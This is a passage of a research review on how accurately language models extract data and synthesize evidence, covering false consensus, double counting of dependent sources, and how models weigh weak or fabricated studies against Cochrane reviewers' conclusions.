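But these scores required an exact match after basic cleanup of abbreviations and number formats. All four models scored zero on the main performance result. They had usually found the right result but expressed it differently, for example as a percentage instead of a decimal. When the team graded this variable by meaning, the models were right in 89.0 to 97.8 percent of articles.

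The same group later regraded all 22 variables by meaning in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026). Overall scores rose to between 80.5 and 83.4 percent, so about 60 to 66 percent of each model's apparent errors were differences in wording or format. Claude Opus 4.5 also moved slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Sanlier and colleagues don't give new scores for each difficulty group, but their totals set a minimum for the hardest one. Claude Opus 4.5 got 1,670 of 2,002 items right in meaning. Even if that included all 1,365 easier items, the other 305 came from the 637 hardest. Its score on the hardest items was therefore at least 48 percent, compared with 8.5 percent under exact matching. The same calculation gives GPT 5.2 at least 39 percent, compared with 2.7 percent. The actual figures are probably higher, since neither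 model is likely to have got every easier item right.

About one answer in six to one in five was still wrong after regrading. The first study also found that models seldom left a field blank when they failed to match the key. This makes errors harder to catch, because a reviewer can spot a blank more easily than a plausible wrong value. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "not reported" in place of an available answer only 26 times, and GPT 5.2 did so 101 times.

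### Which fields are now reliable

Models are most reliable when a paper states a fact once, in a predictable place. Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, tested five models on 43 psychology papers and graded the answers by meaning. Claude 4.6 Opus got 91.3 percent right, Claude 4.5 Haiku 90.6 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.9 percent, GPT-5.2 88.7 percent and GPT-5 mini 79.6 percent. GPT-5 mini often marked items for a human to check (11 percent of the total) rather than giving a wrong answer.

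The table compares selected fields from the psychology and neuroimaging tests.

| Field | Psychology papers, graded by meaning (average of five models, %) | Neuroimaging papers, exact match (range of four models, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | not tested | 98.9–100 |
| Sample size | 98.1 | 4.4–57.1 |
| Measurements per day | 97.2 | not tested |
| Study design | not tested | 83.5–91.2 |
| Whether the data are public | 84.7 | not tested |
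| Device used to collect data | 75.5 | not tested |
| Country | 72.6 | 67.0–72.5 |
| Software packages used for the main estimates | 72.6 | not tested |
| Type of validation | not tested | 1.1–3.3 |

How accurately a model extracts sample sizes depends heavily on the question and the papers. GPT-5.2 matched the answer key on only 4.4 percent of the neuroimaging articles, but it got at least 39 of 43 right in the psychology papers. Strict scoring may explain some of the gap. The neuroimaging articles also often contain several numbers that could pass for the sample size, while the psychology prompt specified which sample to report. A model's score on sample size in one review is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

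Results are harder to extract than background facts, but some systems now extract most of them correctly. In the *MetaRigor* tests of November 2026, Xie and colleagues asked systems for complete trial results, such as the number of events and participants in each group. Their own system scored an F1 of 86.3 percent, and Codex scored 84.6 percent. The other three scored between 48.7 and 74.9 percent. These scores may be much higher than Tan and D'Souza's partly because the models are newer. Another reason is that *MetaRigor* specified the exact comparison, outcome and time point to look for, whereas Tan and D'Souza asked for every association in a paper.

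Some fields may not have one right answer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on 24 papers about microbes and cancer. On questions that needed long answers, the models' answers overlapped with the experts' about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with each other, although GPT-5 did the grading.

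People also make mistakes when they extract data. Simsa and colleagues cite earlier research that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses, and that these errors changed the statistical significance of 7 percent of the pooled results. In their own test, they rechecked 65 entries that most of the models appeared to have got wrong, and corrected the human-made answer key for about 31 percent of them.

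### Whether repeated runs agree

Older models often gave different results when run twice on the same paper. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) ran three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies in three sessions, weeks apart. The models' outputs agreed across sessions for 76 to 91 percent of background facts, but for only 45 to 66 percent of outcome data, which feed directly into a meta-analysis.

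Consistency doesn't imply accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro was consistent on 57 percent of the outcome data but extracted only 28 percent without error. Most of its errors were missing values, so it often left out the same information each time.

A model set to answer with almost no randomness can still give different output from one run to the next. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3-70B this way at the UK Health Security Agency and extracted each of 116 items ten times. On average, the most common answer appeared in 7.1 of the ten runs. This understates the agreement in content, because a change in wording counted as a different answer.

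There is less evidence on newer models, and the best comparison covers judgments rather than numbers. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, from November 2026, GPT-5-mini rated the likelihood that various flaws had biased each study. It gave the same rating in all five runs for 62 percent of items, and its ratings were in the same direction for 90 percent. Gemini-3 had similar results. Using the most common of the five ratings hardly improved agreement with the human reviewers, which suggests that many of the disagreements recurred from run to run. Romanov and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same model changed agreement with reviewers very little, while a vote among different models raised it by three to four percentage points.

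## False consensus from invented agreement and repeated evidence

A synthesis can copy every result correctly and still overstate how many sources agree. A model may attribute one source's finding to several, or it may count multiple reports of the same evidence as separate evidence.

### Findings reported as shared when they are not

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell which findings several documents have in common. They used two existing sets of 500 artificial documents, one of news articles and one of conversations such as medical appointments. Their creators had generated the documents from lists of specific findings and placed each finding in at least six documents, so the researchers knew what every document contained.

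The researchers assembled groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents and asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) to list what each group said about a subtopic. In a second condition, the models had to list only findings that the documents shared. GPT-4o mini then compared each listed point with the answer key.

Depending on the model and the size of the group, up to 45 percent of the points from news articles and up to 75 percent of those from conversations matched nothing in the key. Asking only for shared findings shortened the lists but raised the average error rate by 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Some increase is unsurprising, because a correct finding from a single document counts as an error only when the request is for shared findings.

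The 75 percent includes other errors besides points that the models made up. The researchers also checked more than 700 of the points by hand, all from groups of two documents. For news, made-up points were less than 10 percent of any model's errors. Vague, repetitive and off-topic statements were much more common. When the models had to list only shared findings, between 59 and 67 percent of their errors were findings that the two articles did not share. The models had mostly taken a real finding from one article and listed it as common to both. A check that each finding appears somewhere in the sources would miss this error.

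The models also summarized evidence that did not exist. The team changed 250 examples so that no document discussed the subtopic, and told the models to say so if they found nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79 percent of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44 percent. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest rate of the five, at about 29 percent. The models generally made this mistake more often when given more documents.

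Errors were more common toward the end of the lists, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to add a general takeaway. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in long summaries of single documents. The study divided each summary into five parts and scored how well the source supported each part. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B's scores did not decline steadily in this way. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries.

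This matters for false consensus because the last paragraph of a synthesis often states how far the studies agree. In one comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, summarizing an article in pieces and then merging the summaries raised the score of the last part from 0.64 to 0.75. The models in both studies date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Whether reports admit disagreement

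A model can also create false consensus by leaving out disagreement. Many accuracy checks test only whether some source supports each claim. If five trials find that exercise classes prevent falls and four find that they don't, the sentence "exercise classes prevent falls" passes these checks.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) describes a stricter check, which splits a report into single claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with each document separately. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The sentence "exercise classes prevented falls in some trials but not in others" would not count as conflicted, because documents on both sides support part of it. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly determined whether the evidence conflicted for 93.5 percent of 2,293 test claims. The team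 read 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the answer key.

The team then gave three models documents with opposing views on 100 disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The share of claims in these reports that were conflicted was 51 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53 percent for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54 percent for Qwen3-32B. An instruction to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered each figure by at most two percentage points. Detailed rules about hedging and attribution did no better overall, and raised Qwen3-32B's figure to 56 percent.

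These figures are closer to an upper limit on hidden disagreement than to an estimate of it, because they may include disagreements that the report disclosed. If a report says that one trial found a benefit and another found none, the method may split this into two claims and count both against the report, since each conflicts with the other trial. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules didn't lower the scores.

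In another test, the team told models which of their claims had conflicting evidence and let them answer again. This corrected between 37 and 74 percent of the wrong answers with conflicting evidence, depending on the model, and made less than 4 percent of the right ones wrong. In one of those cases, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because four documents said chewing gum was illegal. Agreement among four documents is a good reason to change an answer only if they didn't all get the claim from the same source.

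### How much evidence dependent sources provide

If the sources share errors, 40 of them can be worth fewer than five. The formula comes from a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use as a starting point. If k sources have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ, then together they are worth

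k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. To see why, take the plain average of the k results. If each error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/k. Correlation between the errors raises this to σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, because errors in the same direction no longer cancel. An average of n independent sources has variance σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

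With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 40 sources are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2) = 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5 independent sources. The real margin of error is then almost three times what it would be if all 40 were independent. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, since 400 are equivalent to 4.95 independent sources and the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

The correlation here is between the sources' errors, not their findings, since two trials may agree because both are right. Their errors correlate if, for example, both trials used the same flawed questionnaire or one model misread both papers in the same way.

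The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of sources, but in real literatures some sources overlap much more than others. Suppose again that twelve reports find that exercise classes prevent fractures, and nine of them repeat the same result from one trial in Sydney. If the four trials are equally precise, a plain average of the twelve reports is only as precise as an average of 1.7 independent trials, because the Sydney trial gets three quarters of the weight. Merging the nine reports into one entry and averaging the four trials makes full use of all four. Double counting therefore makes the estimate less accurate as well as overstating the evidence.

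### A test in which the right confidence is known

In a November 2026 study, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali tested whether models weigh dependent reports correctly. Each of the 2,976 puzzles has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source has its own reading of the fact, which may be wrong, and issues three reports of that reading, which may garble it. Any single report is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied how closely one source's three reports depend on each other, from fully independent to identical. The prompt gave the models the starting odds, the error rates and the source of every report, which was enough to calculate the exact probability.

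Suppose the odds start even and all six reports say yes. Each independent report that says yes multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Six of them bring the odds to about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6 percent. If the reports from each source are copies of one another, only two of the six count, and the odds are about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77.5 percent.

Between these extremes, an extra report from the same source adds some evidence, but less than an independent one. It helps confirm what the source's reading was, but not whether that reading was right. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report adds about half as much evidence as an independent one, and a third report adds less than a fifth as much.

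Claude Opus 5.5's answers were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source at every level of dependence. When a source's three reports were identical, it counted them as nearly three independent ones. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and returned the starting odds. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ran with built-in reasoning on and the other two ran with it off. All four could still write out their working before answering. Two older open-weight models also overcounted identical reports, with Qwen2.5-32B treating three as worth 3.4 independent ones and Gemma 3 27B treating them as worth 5.5.

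A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the model to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows how this changed the error, measured as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one. A positive change means the instruction made the answers worse.

| Correlation between one source's reports | Confidence justified by six agreeing reports, from even odds (%) | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source, in independent reports | Weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them | Change in error, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Change in error, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
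|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 82.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 (identical) | 77.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0 | −0.030 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and used only the earliest report from each source. This made them less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded four of six valid pieces of evidence. An error of 0.044 corresponds to missing the right probability by about 21 percentage points. If all six reports agreed, the models' confidence would fall from 97.6 to 77.5 percent. The loss can be larger when the reports disagree. If one source reports yes three times and the other reports no and then yes twice, the six independent answers justify 92 percent confidence in yes, but the earliest answer from each source gives one yes and one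 no, or 50 percent.

The instruction helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were strongly dependent, because it corrected the model's overcounting. GPT-6 Luna's error fell somewhat when the reports were independent, from 0.079 to 0.065. But GPT-6 Luna gave the answer the instruction called for in only 1 of the 415 puzzles where that answer differed from the starting odds. The instruction seems to have moved the model away from the starting odds and toward the evidence.

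Much of the damage came from keeping the earliest report rather than from counting each source once. The researchers calculated that giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, would more than halve the error when the reports are independent. But any rule that counts each source once discards some evidence unless the extra reports are copies. In a literature review, a reprinted abstract adds nothing, while a twelve-month follow-up of a trial may add a good deal to the six-month paper.

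The study shows that the stronger models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. In a follow-up on 998 puzzles, the prompt described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels, and left out some of the error rates. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact probability in 319 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the numbers. The models no longer had enough information to calculate the exact answer, so these misses aren't necessarily mistakes. Published papers almost never state how strongly their errors correlate, so a model synthesizing them usually has even less information.

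### When copies persuade

Models often treat copies as confirmation when nothing in the prompt explains where the reports came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (November 2026) tested this with false news reports about invented people. The models could answer true, false or unsure. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, called a story true 33 percent of the time after one report and 96 percent after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11 to 59 percent with copies, and to 100 percent with three differently worded versions.

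Some prompts added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every repeated story without the note, but with it accepted only 79 percent of those with three copies and 20 percent of those with ten. The note had little effect on Gemini Flash when the reports were worded differently, and no clear effect on Phi-4 or Llama 3.2. Reworded copies are therefore harder to handle than exact ones, which software can remove before they reach the model.

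*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) compared how language models respond to paraphrases of one document and to independent documents. It introduced GroupQA, a dataset that pairs 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with 15,058 web documents. Naphade first asked each model a question without any documents, then gave it up to ten documents that opposed its answer, either all different or all paraphrases of a single one.

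On a sample of 200 questions, paraphrases changed the answer more often than different documents did for all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 62.9 percent of questions with different documents and 69.8 percent with paraphrases. The other models were DeepSeek-R1-8B, Qwen3-32B and a Gemini 2.5 model. Different documents changed answers more often when there were only one or two, but paraphrases had the larger effect as more were added. People also often fail to discount repeated sources.

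Repetition probably explains much of the gap. The paraphrases may have been clearer than raw web text because a language model wrote them, but clearer writing should also have given them an advantage with only one or two documents.

Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on the smaller models. This suggests that retrieving dissenting sources may also reduce the effect of repeated ones. Order also mattered slightly. With one document supporting its original answer and one opposing it, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep that answer if the supporting document came first.

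Asking the model which source influenced it does not reliably detect these effects. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26 percent of 200 questions. Guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

The way software divides a text into records can change how much weight a language model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (September 2026) gave small open-weight models the same 160 words from one source, either as one record or split into four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

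Part of this effect came from the extra headings and labels that separate records need. When both versions had the same headings and length, the effects were still positive in all 16 comparisons but ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points. The direction can also change with the model and the material. The team wrote four promotional texts from one marketing brief, and presenting them as separate records increased support for the brief's side in three models but reduced it in Mistral 7B.

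Stronger models may be less sensitive to this, but the study suggests a risk for any system that splits papers into passages before a model reads them. A long paper that yields eight passages may get more weight than a short one that yields two, even if each reports one trial of the same size.

### Recognizing a source's history without using it

A model may recognize that two papers report the same trial and still count them twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found this with GPT-5.5 in October. They used sets of medical reports, each with two new reports, one from a trial already in the set and one independent. When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which new report was independent, it answered correctly in 10 of 10 attempts for each of three sets. When they asked it in a separate prompt to weigh the evidence, it gave the same-trial report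 too much credit in 5 of 5 attempts for each set. On later sets, an instruction to group reports by study reduced this error from 4 of 5 attempts to none. The number of attempts is small, but the task is close to what a model does in a medical review.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found a similar gap in how models use a source's track record. Their October study used 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two sources contradict each other. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which claim it would accept. They then swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

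| Model | Correctly identified the better record (%) | Change in choices when the records were swapped (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

The scenarios have no official right answer, but if nothing else separates the sources, the one with the better record is more likely to be right. If the records reflect the sources' true reliability, that source is right 87.5 percent of the time when the two disagree. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source with the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified that source almost every time, but its choices didn't change when the records were swapped.

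Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish copies from independent observations. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second person who passed on the same observation changed them by 5.7 points. Replacing the second person's shared observation with an independent one changed them by 58.7 points. So this model largely ignored copies when the scenario stated where each report came from, information that the GroupQA documents did not provide.

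The same comparison between shared and separate observations changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in scenarios that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, whether the sources were independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. So a model that discounts copies in one setting may not do so in another.

Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt made some models use them more. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 percentage points. Putting the same facts in a structured list made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached a similar level, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point with every prompt.

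## Weak studies taken at face value in medical conclusions

A model can find every study, copy the numbers correctly, count each trial once and still reach the wrong conclusion by giving a badly run study as much weight as a good one. No system in *MetaSyn* got the direction of the conclusion right in more than 62 percent of reviews, but that test could not show whether systems had missed studies or misjudged them. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) ruled out missing studies as a cause of error with a test called MedEvidence, which gave models the same studies that Cochrane reviewers had used.

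Reviewers usually assess the quality of studies separately from pooling their results. In a standard meta-analysis, a study's weight depends on its precision (1 divided by the square of its standard error), so a large trial with a flawed design still gets a large weight. Cochrane reviewers use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if, for example, the trials were small, the results conflicted, or the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. If their doubts are serious enough, they call the effect uncertain even when the pooled estimate looks clear.

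### Turning reviews into questions

Three annotators turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analyzed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyze. A cautious finding such as "X may reduce Y" still counts as "lower". If the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain of it, the annotators dropped the question as ambiguous.

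The annotators kept a question only if the studies that reported usable numbers together carried at least 75 percent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The models received the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and only the abstracts of the rest.

### How often the models matched the reviewers

DeepSeek V3 had the highest score of the 25 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4 percent of questions (95 percent confidence interval 56 to 68). Without the studies, it scored only 32.4 percent, so its result did not come only from memorized reviews. GPT-4.1 was second with 60.4 percent, and the median model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 49.2 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The version that Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) first posted under the same title covered 24 models, and the published one adds GPT-oss-120B.

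| Model | Type | All questions (%) | Questions with abstracts only (%) | Questions with full text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 62.4 | 63.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | general | 60.4 | 61.5 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 58.8 | 60.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | reasoning | 55.2 | 59.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general | 54.8 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | general | 49.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
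| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 33.6 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | medical | 32.8 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

Some of the lowest scores reflect formatting, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched one of the five options. Eight models met that requirement less than 60 percent of the time.

Accuracy generally fell as the input got longer, except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. The number of studies made no clear difference. The best models usually did worse when given abstracts instead of full texts, with DeepSeek R1 losing 4.8 percentage points, so the questions with full text may also be harder for reasons other than length.

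Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, but not reliably beyond that. Reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored slightly below DeepSeek V3. But a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output scored 58.0 percent, almost nine points more than the original. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

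Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical material) did not help and often lowered scores. But one fine-tuned model, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, came close to the best models when questions included only abstracts, and got almost nothing right when they included full texts. Its failures on full texts seem to come more from the long inputs or the answer format than from poor medical judgment.

All the models did worst on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose it and often answered "no difference" instead. They also did better when the studies agreed. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study individually supported the reviewers' answer, and 41 percent of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported. Clinicians agreed with those judgments 74 percent of the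 time.

### A trial that reviewers doubted and models did not

Schools could let people who had been in contact with someone infected with the coronavirus keep attending if they took daily tests, or require them to isolate for ten days. One question is which policy led to more infections, with or without symptoms. Its only source is one trial, whose full text is free to read.

The Cochrane reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval included both more and fewer infections. Staff results were available from only 76 percent of the schools that used isolation and 83 percent of those that used daily tests.

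DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing an infection rate 0.96 times as high with daily tests (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). That interval is consistent with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more, so it can't show that the policies are equally safe. The model also didn't mention the missing data, and it conflated two outcomes by citing a figure that covered only infections with symptoms. None of the 24 models in the first version of the test got this question right.

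The models also all missed a question about whether the drug doxepin reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The only trial had 12 patients, which the reviewers considered too few to support a conclusion. Because the trial reported a statistically significant result, DeepSeek R1 answered that the drug reduces fatigue. But models sometimes account for such weaknesses in the evidence. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to answer "uncertain effect" about a trial with only two cases of a bowel disease among 87 infants.

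More skepticism would not fix every error. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. No single trial found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". But when the trials were pooled, survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). A model that only counts significant results will miss a real effect that is too small for any single trial to detect.

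Polzak and colleagues also had the models summarize each study and grade its evidence before answering. The weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. This may be because the grading scale in the prompt ranked evidence mainly by study type, while the reviewers' doubts often concerned missing data or small numbers within randomized trials.

### Fabricated statistics that models can recognize

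A model may overlook a flaw because it can't recognize the flaw or because it doesn't check for one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested six models to distinguish between these explanations: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. The tests used business and public health figures rather than clinical trials.

In each test, the model reads a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gives its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, supported their estimate. In the valid version, the analyst describes a study of 2,400 accounts and reports that 75 percent of customers stay, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 78 percent.

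In the fabricated version, the method is the same but the interval is 74.97 to 75.03 percent, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. An interval as narrow as the fabricated one would require about 8 million accounts.

The other two scenarios contain less obvious flaws. In a marketing experiment, the analyst divides 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the public health scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical cases, which is too high for measurements this noisy.

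When asked to review the analyst's claim alone, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. Five of the six identified the impossible correlation 75 to 97 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20 percent. No model identified the impossible p-value more than 23 percent of the time. Because the models also criticized every valid claim, a response counted as identifying an error only if it named the specific flaw.

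The researchers then measured how much each model relied on the analyst in the full chat, using

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the other three. A score of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number. For example, if the analyst says 49 percent and the others average 82, an estimate of 60 gives a score of 0.67.

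When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across all models and scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method raised the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still settled on 52 to 55 percent, close to the analyst's 49 percent.

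This average combines scenarios with different results. In the customer scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, the stronger models partly discounted the flawed evidence. With impossible statistics, the analyst had 44 percent of the four sources' total influence on Sonnet 4.5, the same as with no statistics. With valid statistics, the analyst had 66 percent. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. In the marketing scenario, the models may have accepted the impossible p-value simply because they couldn't identify it as impossible.

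The public health scenario is the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Opus 4.5 recognized the impossible correlation 96 percent of the time when asked, yet the analyst influenced it more with that correlation (84 percent) than with a plausible one (75 percent).

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to run. The table shows how much the models relied on the analyst with and without the checklist.

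| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

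The checklist helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, since the gap in trust between the two widened for all six models. The paper nevertheless describes the result as blanket skepticism, because the models that became more suspicious of impossible statistics also trusted valid ones less. The checklist is less useful in practice, since whoever writes it has to know which flaws to expect. Telling the models to think critically had no meaningful effect.

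A model that scores well at appraising single studies may not apply the same standards when it combines them. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found a similar gap when models read abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, which is wording that makes a result look better than it was. The models could detect spin when asked, but it influenced their reading of the results more than it influenced clinicians', and they repeated it in plain-language summaries.

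Some models may be unable to rate evidence without seeing the studies. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind short clinical claims, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations scored 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the classifier relied largely on the wording of the claims, so its score is only weak evidence that the models represent how strong the underlying studies are.

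### Conclusions written from abstracts

In MedEvidence, models choose one of five answers, but real syntheses are written in prose. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had seven models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses from the abstracts of the included studies, usually about 11 per meta-analysis. Three models, one of which (o4-mini) was also among the seven, scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the original. Their scores correlated fairly well with those of nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health, most with about two years of experience.

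Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17. A 3 means that the conclusion has the main findings but lacks details, so the typical conclusion was incomplete rather than wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 using only the title and its own knowledge, and giving it all the right abstracts raised that only to 3.16. The medical model MedGemma was not significantly better than Gemma, the general model it came from, when both had the abstracts.

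In another condition, the team reversed the findings in every abstract. All seven models then wrote conclusions that scored about 1. Ha and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't reject false evidence, but the prompt told the models to rely strictly on the abstracts and not to add outside knowledge. The false abstracts were also written to be plausible. A model that followed its instructions would have repeated the false findings, so the result doesn't show whether it could have recognized them.

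### Whether disagreeing with Cochrane is an error

Cochrane's conclusions are judgments, and two competent reviewers can read the same trials differently. MedEvidence partly addresses this by having three clinicians from outside the project each answer 20 questions with the same material as the models, taking about ten minutes per question. They matched Cochrane 71.7 percent of the time on average. For each question, at least one clinician gave Cochrane's answer, so it is generally possible to reach Cochrane's conclusions from this material alone.

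But the clinicians also disagreed with Cochrane on more than a quarter of their answers, and agreed with each other only moderately. Some of the models' errors were probably judgment calls too. With so few questions, the clinicians' nine-point lead over DeepSeek V3 could also be due to chance.

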